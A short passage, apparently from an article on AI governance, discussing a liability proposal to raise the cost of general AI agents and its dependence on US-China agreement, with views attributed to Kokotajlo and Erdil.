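Aguirre's proposal is meant to change the economics by using liability to make the general agent more expensive. But a developer outside the law's jurisdiction could sell the same agent without the extra cost. The proposal therefore depends on agreement between the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon superintelligence might come, told Patel that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed.
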